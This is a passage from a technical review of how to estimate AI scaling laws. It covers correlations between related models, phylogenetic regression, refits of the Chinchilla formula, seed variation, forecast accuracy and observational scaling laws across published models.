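| Separately trained, different laboratories | 2,625 | 1.159 | 1.568 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

Models that the same laboratory trained separately produce more similar text than models from different laboratories, but their weights are no more similar. The second and third rows show that weights can also show almost no sign that one model was derived from another. For example, Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by cutting down Llama-3.1-8B and training the smaller model further by distillation, but the Spanner distance between the two is 1.565.

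The same-laboratory figure comes mostly from pairs of Qwen models, so the comparison is good evidence that Qwen models write alike but weak evidence about other laboratories. The counts match those of a test set in which 87 of the 117 models are Qwen models, so at least 88% of the 3,807 same-laboratory pairs must be pairs of Qwen models. The 95% intervals for the two PhyloLM medians, 0.65 to 0.92 and 1.00 to 1.30, don't overlap, but they come from resampling lineages, which treats separately trained generations of Qwen as independent.

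### Descent or shared habits?

As with species, the relevant measure of closeness for a fitted trend is the correlation between two models' deviations from the line. Neither distance measures this correlation directly, so the analyst has to decide which is the better proxy.

Descent alone is too narrow a measure of how closely models are related. Pythia is a set of open models with public checkpoints from throughout their training. Two training runs of its 410-million-parameter model started from the same weights and used nearly the same text, with duplicates removed for one run. The Spanner distance between them rose from 0 at the start to 1.46 after 4,000 steps and 1.55 at the end, almost as large as for unrelated models. But because the two models have the same design, the same size and nearly the same data, they would probably deviate from a general trend in the same direction. An analyst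 relying on Spanner would still count them as two independent observations.

In 1889 Francis Galton objected that societies aren't independent data points because they share a history and exchange innovations. Anthropologists call this "Galton's problem", and *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) traces how several disciplines came to address it. Among AI developers, this exchange happens through common training data, published methods and the outputs of one another's models.

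How much descent matters also depends on what is being measured. One method in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* predicted a model's results by averaging those of its immediate relatives. Among relatives of Qwen2.5-7B, these predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with actual results on a test of multistep reasoning, 0.43 on difficult science questions, and only 0.18 on following instructions. The low correlation for following instructions makes sense, because people often fine-tune a model to change how it does this. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 18 test models.

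Descent is probably the better guide to how closely models are related on a leaderboard full of fine-tunes, while shared data and habits are probably more useful for a trend across separately trained models. A collection that includes both kinds of model needs both measures.

### How alike relatives behave

On Hugging Face's leaderboard, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Kim and colleagues calculated this from 349 models and estimated what makes a pair agree. With accuracy held fixed, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. These effects are more relevant to a scaling trend than the raw agreement rate, because some of the raw agreement comes from similar ability.

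On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, two models from the same company agreed only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average ones. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them, but such close agreement suggests one.

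Lineage also helps predict scores. Across 2,934 models, the main method in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* used lineage, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with actual performance. A neural network that used each model's architecture, type and size, but not its lineage, reached 0.26. Averaging relatives' results gave 0.52.

These results overstate how well lineage predicts deviations from a trend, because fine-tunes and merges usually have the same size as their parents. The relatives of Qwen2.5-7B are a stricter test because they are all the same size. Among them, the lineage method reached a correlation of 0.72, the neural network 0.46, and the simple average 0.37. With 18 test models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.72 is about 0.38 to 0.89. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that related models deviate from a trend in similar ways.

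Another way to measure dependence is to estimate how many independent models a group of related variants is equivalent to. Before one release, Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 and published the best. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how much such a search can inflate the winner's score. It finds that 27 correlated variants require the same significance threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation.

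That result applies only to the best of a group, not to a slope or an average. With a correlation of 0.56, which Yang and Chen use as an illustration, 27 variants give only as much information about an average as 1.7 independent models. Averaging doesn't remove the luck that all the variants share, but each variant's own luck still gives the group another chance at a higher top score.

Yang and Chen also found that the correlation within one family of five Qwen fine-tunes was 0.90, 0.46 or 0.92, depending on how it was calculated. Even one family therefore doesn't have a single correlation that suits every score. The 0.90 figure pools every question from two benchmarks, so it mostly reflects MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. The 0.46 figure applies to the average of the two benchmark scores, which a leaderboard might report. Most of the chance variation in that average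 (91%) comes from the other benchmark, GSM8K, which has only 1,319 questions and a correlation of 0.40. The 0.92 figure treats whole MMLU subjects, instead of single questions, as the random sample. All three figures describe luck in the choice of questions, which is only one source of deviations from a trend.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared failures from unrelated text. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately. They then removed the part that text length and character frequency could explain. Pairs whose answers still differed more by this measure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, with ability and similarity of meaning held fixed. The average partial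 correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in ranks.

Greater distance in meaning, by contrast, did not predict fewer shared errors after controlling for the compression measure. LLM DNA also relies on meaning, so it may be excellent at identifying related models but poor at predicting which models fail together.

### Ancestry that is not a tree

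Merged models have several parents. Of the 143 Qwen2.5-7B relatives in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, 81 are merges. Suppose a developer averages two unrelated models whose deviations from the trend are independent and equally variable. If the merged model's deviation is the average of theirs, it has a correlation of 0.71 with each parent's deviation, while the parents' deviations are uncorrelated with each other. No tree can produce this pattern, because on a tree two models that are each close to a third must also be close to each other.

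*Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (2024) compares repeated merging to inbreeding because merging closely related models produces models that hardly differ. Merging can therefore add many entries to a leaderboard but almost no new information.

Biologists have methods for species that hybridize, including those in *Leveraging graphical model techniques to study evolution on phylogenetic networks* (2024). To apply them to merged AI models, an analyst needs to know each model's parents and their weights in the merge, which developers don't always publish. The assumption that a merge averages its parents' deviations may also be wrong, since some merges outperform both parents.

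Distillation passes on behaviour but not weights, so the Spanner distance between a distilled model and its teacher is 1.568, the same as between unrelated models. Output-based methods should be better at detecting distillation, but the evidence so far is disappointing. In seven cases, the median PhyloLM distance was 0.987 between student and teacher, and 0.796 between the teacher and the student's base model before distillation. The samples are too small to show that distillation moved the students away from their teachers, but they also don't show that PhyloLM detects distillation.

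Relatedness is even harder to measure for closed models, because outsiders can't compare their weights and a chat interface adds hidden text to every prompt, which distorts PhyloLM's comparisons. Yax and colleagues could test only 14 of their 45 closed models under the same conditions as the open ones. The leading models, which matter most for forecasts, are usually closed.

Treating fine-tuning as random drift is also a problem. Under Brownian motion, a child model differs from its parent by one set of random changes and two siblings differ by two, so siblings should be less alike than a parent and child. Laufer and colleagues found the reverse when they compared the descriptive metadata of models on Hugging Face. Metadata doesn't measure behaviour, but scores could easily follow the same pattern. If ten developers turn the same base model into a chatbot, all ten chatbots will probably be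 better than the base model at following instructions. An analyst can allow for this by adding a predictor for the type of fine-tuning.

### From distances to a regression

An analyst who has measured the distances can turn them into the covariance matrix C of a phylogenetic regression as follows:

1. Choose a distance d that should be proportional to the expected squared difference between two models' deviations. Under Brownian motion, this is the length of the path between them on the tree. For Spanner the natural choice is D², because many small, independent changes add up on that scale.
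2. Build a tree by neighbour joining and replace each measured distance with the path length on the tree.
3. Choose a root and measure each model's distance r from it. Wu and colleagues put the root halfway between the two most distant models.
4. Calculate each entry of the matrix as C_ij = (r_i + r_j − d_ij)/2, which is the length of the path that models i and j share.
5. Use C in the regression, estimate Pagel's λ, and compare the fit with that of an ordinary regression.

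The four invented models from the explanation of phylogenetic regression have path lengths of 0.4 within a family and 2 between families, and each is at distance 1 from the root. Step 4 gives (1 + 1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.8 within families and (1 + 1 − 2)/2 = 0 between them. This is the same matrix as before, so the slope is again 4.46.

A misplaced root doesn't affect the slope if λ is 1. Moving the root changes each entry C_ij by a term for model i plus a term for model j, and these terms cancel because the slope depends only on differences between models. If λ is below 1, the root's position affects the slope because λ shrinks the shared path, which is measured from the root.

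Correlations between models can also be taken directly from their similarities, without a tree. The PhyloLM similarity S and Spanner's cos D are both cosines of angles between vectors. A matrix of such cosines is always a valid correlation matrix, so it never implies a negative variance for any combination of models. This approach can accommodate merged models.

The choice of matrix can greatly change how many independent models a sample is equivalent to. PhyloLM gives models from different laboratories a similarity of 0.31, and separately trained models from the same laboratory 0.46. Similarity common to all pairs affects only the intercept, and subtracting it and rescaling leaves a similarity of (0.46 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31), or about 0.21, within a laboratory. For estimating an average score, 40 separately trained models, ten from each of four laboratories, would then count as about 14 independent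 models under PhyloLM and 40 under Spanner.

Both answers assume that similarity in text or weights equals correlation in deviations, which the distances alone can't establish. It is better to estimate from the scores how much the matrix should count. *Meta-analysis with the glmmTMB R package* (2026) shows how to do this with standard software, using 955 measured effects of plant diversity on the leaves of 102 species. The regression includes one species effect whose correlations follow the evolutionary tree and another that is independent between species. Their estimated variances were 0.296 and 0.106, so ancestry accounts for 0.296/0.402, or 74%, of the variation between species.

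An analyst could include one effect based on weights and another based on outputs, and see which explains more of the deviations, but a few dozen models would rarely be enough to separate them. Using outputs also risks circularity. Large models may write alike because they are large or because they solve the same problems. The correction would then absorb part of the scaling trend the analyst wants to estimate. Weights and documented ancestry are safer because they aren't derived from test answers.

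Two further assumptions look doubtful. The first is that models the same distance apart differ equally in their deviations, whichever family they belong to. Wu and colleagues found longer branches for Qwen and Gemma than for Llama, which they interpret as faster evolution, but scores may not have changed at the same pace. Their distance is also far from proportional to the amount of training. Fine-tuning a Llama model on 10 mathematical examples moved it by 0.69, and using 10,000 moved it by only 0.80. The second assumption is that every family has the same slope. A distance matrix can't correct for differing slopes, so the regression would still need random slopes.

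### No application to scaling trends so far

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that fitted a phylogenetic regression to an AI scaling trend. Yax and colleagues mention scaling laws as a possible use of their distances but leave it for later research. Arcadia Science (2025) warns that shared evolutionary history can bias AI models trained on biological data, but it means the history shared by the species in the data, not by the AI models.

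The closest existing method is the one in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*. It represents each model by a list of hidden numbers and penalizes differences between parents and children:

½ Σ A_uv ‖m_u − m_v‖²

Here m_u is the list for model u, and A_uv is 1 if one of the two models derives from the other and 0 otherwise. A merged model has a link to each parent. The penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that the hidden numbers of related models are correlated. A phylogenetic covariance matrix makes the same assumption about their deviations. But the method predicts scores and doesn't estimate a slope for size, so it doesn't provide a corrected error bar for a scaling trend.

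The missing study could be done with public leaderboard data. Following Jäger's comparison for languages, it could compare a regression that ignores ancestry with one that includes an effect for each family and one that uses a tree. The results would show whether detailed ancestry adds anything to a simple list of families, and whether it changes the slope.

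## Experiments on model families trained for the purpose

Analysts who train the models themselves don't need to estimate how closely the models are related. They can choose a recipe, train models with it at several sizes and fit a curve to the losses. Because the models share a recipe, the within-family slope reflects scale and not differences between developers. However, the result is evidence about only one family, no matter how many models they train.

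A recipe also can't keep every setting fixed. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, usually has to change with model size. The team therefore follows a rule for choosing such settings, and if the rule suits large models better than small ones, it changes the curve's slope. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tries four random settings per size would therefore have a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. The small models would tend to look worse than they need to, which makes the curve too steep. The researchers saw no scaling law with four settings per size, and got an accurate one only when they searched 256.

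### The formula for loss

Most teams use a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularized in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). E is the floor. The second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss due to limited data.

Training takes about 6ND operations. For a fixed compute C, the loss is lowest when aA/N^a = bB/D^b, because at that point moving a little compute from data to parameters lowers A/N^a by as much as it raises B/D^b. The best N therefore grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)). The loss above the floor then falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)), which is the power law in compute with α = ab/(a+b).

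Fitting the formula means finding the five numbers E, A, B, a and b. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. For each run, the analyst takes the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. Each difference adds a penalty that is quadratic up to a difference of 0.001 and linear beyond that, so a few failed runs can't dominate the fit. An optimizer adjusts the five numbers to reduce the total penalty. Because it can settle on a poor solution, the analyst starts it from 4,500 combinations of values and keeps the best result.

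### Kaplan against Hoffmann

The best-known dispute about scaling laws concerned how to divide compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that parameters should grow much faster than data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, and accordingly trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter. Several well-known language models trained before this correction had too little data for their size.

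*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) summarizes two later explanations. Pearce and Song attributed much of the discrepancy to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embeddings out of their parameter counts. Embeddings are the table that gives each token in the vocabulary its own list of numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a small model with 8 layers of width 512 has about 25 million parameters in its layers and another 26 million in the table. A large model with 80 layers of width 8,192 has about 64 billion in its layers and only 0.4 billion in the table. Leaving out the table halves the apparent size of the small model but hardly changes that of the large one, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

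Porian and colleagues traced the discrepancy to three other choices: whether to count the last layer's computation, how long to spend raising the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to tune the optimizer separately for each model size. These choices also matter most for small models. Training more models in the same way would not have exposed these errors, because every model would have shared them.

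*Small-Scale Experiments* found that six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable scaling laws. A count can be good enough for predicting loss and still give the wrong division of compute between parameters and data, so this result doesn't refute Pearce and Song.

Hoffmann and colleagues made an error of their own. They had estimated the best division in three ways, and the third, which used the formula above, disagreed with the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the more than 400 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, then refitted the formula. The two fits compare as follows, with the losses calculated from the published parameters:

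| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Data exponent b | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Loss at 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Recommended tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The new fit agrees with the first two methods and with the way Hoffmann and colleagues actually trained Chinchilla.

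The original confidence intervals were also far too narrow. For the exponent that governs how the best model size grows with compute, Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The 80% interval that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated was about 50 times as wide.

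One of the original authors later explained that the team's software had averaged the penalties over runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the optimizer stopped too early. The same thing happened each time they refitted the formula to resampled data, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values and looked extremely stable. The error in the interval had nothing to do with using related models. The advice to grow parameters and data equally still held after the correction, and the 2025 robustness study confirmed it after altering the original analysis in several ways.

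### Different curves through the same points

The two fits in the table give almost the same loss at a billion parameters and gradually diverge above that. A fit with a higher loss floor and a faster decline toward it can match a set of losses about as well as one with a lower floor and a slower decline.

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) fitted the formula to four published sets of training runs in the usual way, then looked for other curves that matched each set at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the highest and lowest of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of that range reflects poor optimization, because the usual procedure left the total penalty 2% to 180% above its minimum. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75.

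These ratios in compute correspond to much smaller differences in loss. With the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.178), so a 14-fold difference in compute changes it by a factor of only 1.6. At 300 times Chinchilla's compute, the loss above the floor would be about 0.06, so a gap of a few hundredths in predicted loss corresponds to a large ratio in compute. Anyone who uses a scaling law to estimate the compute needed for a given loss should expect a much larger error than someone who predicts the loss itself.

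*Small-Scale Experiments* found the same problem by repeating the estimate. The researchers drew independent samples of 128 runs each, from models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, and fitted a law to each sample. The laws agreed well near the data but diverged at larger scales, mainly because their estimates of the floor varied widely. That variation is expected, because models this small have losses far above the floor. The formula from the 2024 replication gives a loss of about 4.2 for a model with 34 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, and the floor makes up only 1.8 of that.

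The uncertainty can change which of two designs looks better. The same study compared two places to put the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a model within a stable range. Placing them before each main computation (pre-norm) worked better than placing them after (post-norm) at every size in the study's range. When the researchers let each design have its own floor, the curves crossed beyond that range and post-norm came out ahead, but with a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. The researchers sensibly put more weight on the comparison at sizes near those they had tested.

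The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 runs. The usual one had an average error of 1.03% and put the floor on loss at about 0.22, while a more flexible one had an error of 0.82% and put the floor at zero. The errors are so close that they give little reason to prefer either formula, but only the usual one implies that progress must eventually stop.

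### What a different random seed changes

Two models of the same size trained with the same recipe still differ, because training starts from random parameters and uses the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. This variation is independent from run to run, so ordinary standard errors describe it correctly.

Most teams train only one model per size, so they can't measure how much results vary between random seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the open Pythia models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Scores were mostly consistent across seeds. Using four tests on which every size did better than guessing, the researchers looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They found two among the 50, both at 410 million parameters, and both had sudden jumps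 in loss during training. The rule may have missed others, because two equally bad runs among ten inflate the standard deviation enough to keep both within the threshold.

A team that trained only one 410-million-parameter model would have had a one in five chance of getting one of these two. A bad run distorts a forecast most when it occurs at the largest size, which is 410 million in this set. If a team fits a straight line to five evenly spaced sizes, an error in the largest model shifts the forecast one step beyond the data by 80% of that error, and the forecast three steps beyond by 120%. The same error in the middle model shifts either forecast by only 20%.

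Choshen and colleagues found that single bad runs could spoil forecasts in published families too, and that cross-validation (leaving out part of the data to test the fit) failed to identify those runs. They recommend using a limited budget to train more model sizes rather than to repeat the same size with different seeds, and they consider five models a safe number. This is good advice for making a forecast, but without repeats it is harder to put an error bar on it, because the analyst can't separate chance variation from a curve of the wrong shape.

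They also found that forecasts improve if the analyst includes losses from partway through training but leaves out the earliest ones. For Meta's OPT models and Pythia, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. Thousands of checkpoints can help locate the curve, but the error bar should still depend on the number of runs, because checkpoints from one run share a seed as well as a recipe.

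Models with similar scores can still give different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often models trained with different random seeds gave the same answer, on a scale from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training, agreement was only about 0.5. Models that differ only in their seed can therefore disagree on many questions, so such disagreement is weak evidence that two models are unrelated.

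### Forecasts of larger models

A good test of a scaling law is to predict a model's loss before training it. The Marin project, an open research community, did this for Delphi, a series of models built with one recipe. According to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page describing one of the models, the team preregistered its forecast for the largest model and came within 0.2% of the final loss. That model has 25 billion parameters and used about 300 times as much compute as the largest runs used to fit the law.

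A small percentage error is impressive only if the loss changed a lot. The formula from the 2024 replication suggests that a 300-fold increase in compute reduces the loss from about 2.4 to 2.0, so a forecast of no improvement would have missed by around 19%, far more than the 0.2% error. Choshen and colleagues found a similar average error, 18%, when they assumed that the largest model in each published family would do no better than the best smaller one.

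In an easier test, a fit to versions of the trading model *M3* with up to 366 million parameters predicted the loss of a 1.27-billion-parameter version to within 0.53%. But the floor makes up more than 90% of that loss, and the published formula implies that the extra parameters reduced the loss by only about 1.1%. Predicting no change would therefore have given an error only about twice as large.

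In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to 136 combinations of compute and model size, then predicted the results of five models trained afterwards with up to 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. The researchers had tried several learning rates and seeds for each combination and kept only the best run, so the law describes carefully tuned models.

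Success also depends on the choice of formula. *Meta Models* (2026) compared forecasts for seven Delphi models outside the fitted range. The Marin team's forecasts missed by 0.018 on average, while the usual formula, fitted to the same series, missed by 0.149, about eight times as much. A machine-learning method that corrected the formula's errors got the average down to 0.009, though with the results already known. *Skaling* (2026) reports a similar weakness in the usual formula. It raises the sum of the parameter and data terms to a further power:

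L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^g

This version's average error was 0.60%, about a quarter of the usual formula's, on 112 high-compute runs that the researchers had left out of the fit.

The seven Delphi models are closer to one trial of one curve than to seven independent trials. They cover only three levels of compute, with three seeds at each of the lower two and a single model at the top. An error in the curve affects all the seeds at one level alike, and an error in its slope pushes all three levels in the same direction. Successful forecasts are also more likely to be published than failed ones, so the published record probably makes forecasts look somewhat more reliable than they are.

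### Borrowing another family's parameters

A team with a new recipe might want to avoid training a series of models. Checkpoints from a single model show how loss falls with more data, but not with more parameters. Choshen and colleagues tried taking the two numbers that describe the effect of parameter count, A and a, from earlier published work and estimating the rest from the new family.

For OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model predicted the loss of the 7-billion model with an error below 1%. For OPT, the error in predicting the 175-billion model was 37% from the 8.7-billion model, 25% from the 13-billion model and 15% from the 30-billion model. The first two errors are larger than the 18% average error from assuming no improvement at all. The size gap explains only part of the difference between the families, because OPT's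 error was much larger than OLMo's even when the increase in size was similar, at about sixfold for OPT and sevenfold for OLMo. The largest increase for OPT was 20-fold.

It may seem odd that borrowing ever works when exponents differ so much between families. Part of the answer is that A and a vary together. If two families have about the same parameter term k at some typical size N₀, then A/N₀^a = k, and so

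log A = log k + a · log N₀

Families with higher exponents have higher values of A, and their curves can be nearly the same around N₀. Choshen and colleagues found a linear relation between A and a, and another between B and b. Three combined quantities captured 99.49% of the variation in all five parameters.

The same relation appears when an analyst fits many nearly equivalent curves to one family. Some of the differences between published exponents are therefore probably estimation error, and the true exponents may vary less than the published ones. Measuring how much they vary would require standard errors for each family's exponent that account for uncertainty in the floor.

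Some differences in slope are real, however. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, trained two kinds of image-and-text model, CLIP and MaMMUT, over a wide range of compute. CLIP made fewer errors at small scales, but MaMMUT made fewer at large ones. The evidence is strong because the error curves crossed between 10^19 and 10^20 operations on all three training datasets, in tests of both classification and retrieval. A team that compared the two designs only at small scale would have chosen the worse one for a large model.

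### Why benchmark scores are harder to forecast

A smooth fall in loss can produce an abrupt rise in a benchmark score. Suppose a question has a 20-token answer, and the model gets credit only if every token is right. If its average loss on those tokens is ℓ, the probability of generating the whole answer is e^(−20ℓ). In this invented example, ℓ halves with every tenfold increase in compute:

| Training compute | Loss per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
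|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.40 | 0.03% |
| 10^21 | 0.20 | 1.8% |
| 10^22 | 0.10 | 14% |
| 10^23 | 0.05 | 37% |

The losses lie on a straight line on log-log axes, so two or three models are enough to predict the next one's loss. But on a test of 100 such questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second would get about two right, which gives little indication of how the larger models will score. An error of just 0.02 in the predicted loss also changes the predicted score by a factor of about 1.5. Zhao and Ren likewise point out that nonlinear scoring can make an ability appear to emerge suddenly.

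On a multiple-choice test, a model can assign more and more probability to the right answer but gain no marks until that answer becomes more likely than the wrong ones. Marin Community reports that Delphi's scores stay near chance below about 10^21 operations, even while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. Loss also has less sampling noise, because it is usually averaged over far more tokens than a benchmark has questions.

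In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often benchmark trends are regular enough to extrapolate. They took results on 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether scores rose in a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Scores did so on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, they fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to classify. All 46 results come from one collection of models, so a flaw in a few models could affect many tasks at once. The study is therefore good evidence that irregular trends are common, but not a reliable estimate of how common they are elsewhere.

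Experimental details also changed the results. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks across two studies that used several of the same training datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second. The studies differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A flat line over a narrow range is therefore weak evidence that scale doesn't matter.

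The choice of text for measuring loss mattered too. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than models trained on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. This problem is milder within a family. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities, even if their architectures differ. Its own pre-norm and post-norm models followed a common trend. Loss is therefore a good index of ability within a family, though the analyst still has to learn how it translates into a score.

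Some benchmark forecasts are accurate. Nezhurina and colleagues predicted that a large CLIP model would classify 79.6% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard image test, with a 95% interval from 78.8% to 80.4%. It classified 79.2% correctly. For a large MaMMUT model, they predicted 82.0%, with an interval from 81.5% to 82.6%, but the model reached only 80.3%. The forecasts assumed mostly fresh training data, whereas these models were trained on each image about nine times, which may explain the shortfall. The interval accounted for uncertainty in the fitted curve but not for this difference in training.

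The Marin team tried to avoid the problem of abrupt scores by forecasting in two steps. They first predicted a smooth quantity from compute, such as the loss on worked solutions to mathematics problems, then converted it into a score with an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) retested this method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by fitting only the smallest Delphi models and predicting the larger ones. The predictions were poor when enough of the large models were left out of the fit. The S-shaped curve fitted well, and the error came from the first step, forecasting the loss. A smooth measure therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast, especially when it covers only a narrow kind of text. The loss on solutions also followed scale much less cleanly in families that had received further training after pretraining, as most published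 models have.

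## Comparisons across published models

Most general claims about AI models are based on models that the researchers didn't train themselves. Collecting published scores costs far less than training a family of models at several sizes, and it lets researchers include much larger models and models from many developers. But each developer chose size, data and methods together, so the effect of scale is hard to separate from the effects of the other choices.

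### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) built scaling laws from about 100 public models without training any themselves. Model families need different amounts of compute to reach the same benchmark score, so a single curve of score against compute fits them badly. The researchers therefore treated scores as depending on a few general capabilities, which in turn depend on compute. They propose that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities, and that models with the same capabilities get similar scores whichever family they belong to.

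Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes how the method works. The capabilities come from the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of those scores that vary most between models. Three such sums capture 96.7% of the variation in all seven scores, and the first alone captures about 80%. Each model's capabilities, s, are its values on the three sums. Within a family f, they rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

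s = t_f · log C + v_f

The slopes t_f and levels v_f belong to that family alone. A single S-shaped curve, shared by all families, then converts capabilities into a score on some further test:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β·s + α)))

As an invented example with only one capability, suppose that family A has s = log₁₀C − 21, family B has s = log₁₀C − 22, and the curve has β = 2 and α = −3:

| Training compute | Capability of A | Score of A | Capability of B | Score of B |
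|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1 | 27% | 0 | 5% |
| 10^23 | 2 | 73% | 1 | 27% |
| 10^24 | 3 | 95% | 2 | 73% |

The two families are up to 46 points apart when plotted against compute, but all six models lie on one curve when plotted against capability. An analyst who had seen only the weaker models could extend that curve to the stronger ones.

Ruan and colleagues report that several abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from small models. They also used simpler tests to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. According to Kearns, their predictions were more accurate than those based on compute or parameter counts. The agent result is less of a forecast than it may seem, because it used GPT-4's own scores on the simpler tests. Predicting a model's score on one test from its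 scores on others is easier than predicting how a model that hasn't been trained yet will do on any of them.

The design accounts for relatedness between models better than a single line does. The first step gives each family its own level and slope, so a developer with unusually good data doesn't distort the estimated effect of compute in other families. But the second step pools all the models. If a developer has prepared its whole family for the new test, every member will lie above the shared curve, and ten such models will provide little more evidence about the curve than one.

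The first step also needs models of several sizes from each family. *Sloth* (Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025) needs fewer. It explains scores by a few skills that depend on model size and the amount of training data. Families can differ in efficiency but share the rest of the formula, so Sloth can make predictions for a family with very few published models if that family's skills rise with scale much as they do in other families. The skills can be hard to interpret. Hardy and colleagues point out that Sloth's general knowledge skill mattered eight times as much for Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, as for MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

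### Does the leading factor measure ability or size?

Kearns objects that principal component analysis has no term for measurement error. If one test has confusing instructions, the resulting errors become part of the estimated capabilities. Factor analysis, the usual method in psychology, gives each test its own error term but normally leaves out model size. Kearns combines the two approaches. In the combined model, capabilities depend on the logarithm of the parameter count, and scores depend on capabilities plus an error specific to each test.

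Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. Kearns withheld one subtask at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted their relation to the withheld subtask using the lowest 80% of its scores, and then predicted the highest 20%. On a transformed scale, the mean squared error was 3.56 using parameter counts alone, 1.47 using principal components and 1.16 using the combined method.

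Both capability-based methods therefore beat parameter counts by a wide margin, but the difference between them is not significant (p = 0.64). Kearns's test treated the two methods' errors as unrelated, although both came from the same 19 subtasks. Comparing them subtask by subtask gives a p-value of about 0.18, and a single subtask, on sequences of events, accounts for 70% of the difference in average error. The study is good evidence for the general approach of Ruan and colleagues, but its support for the refinement is weak.

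Splitting the models by score also leaves close relatives on both sides of the cutoff. A fine-tune just above the cutoff may have its parent just below, which makes the fine-tune easier to predict than a model from a new family. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* avoided this problem by removing the target model's relatives before fitting.

Kearns also claims that the dominant factor in such analyses is a proxy for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 subtasks, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the subtasks share, and parameter count explained 47% of the variation in that factor. In the combined model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

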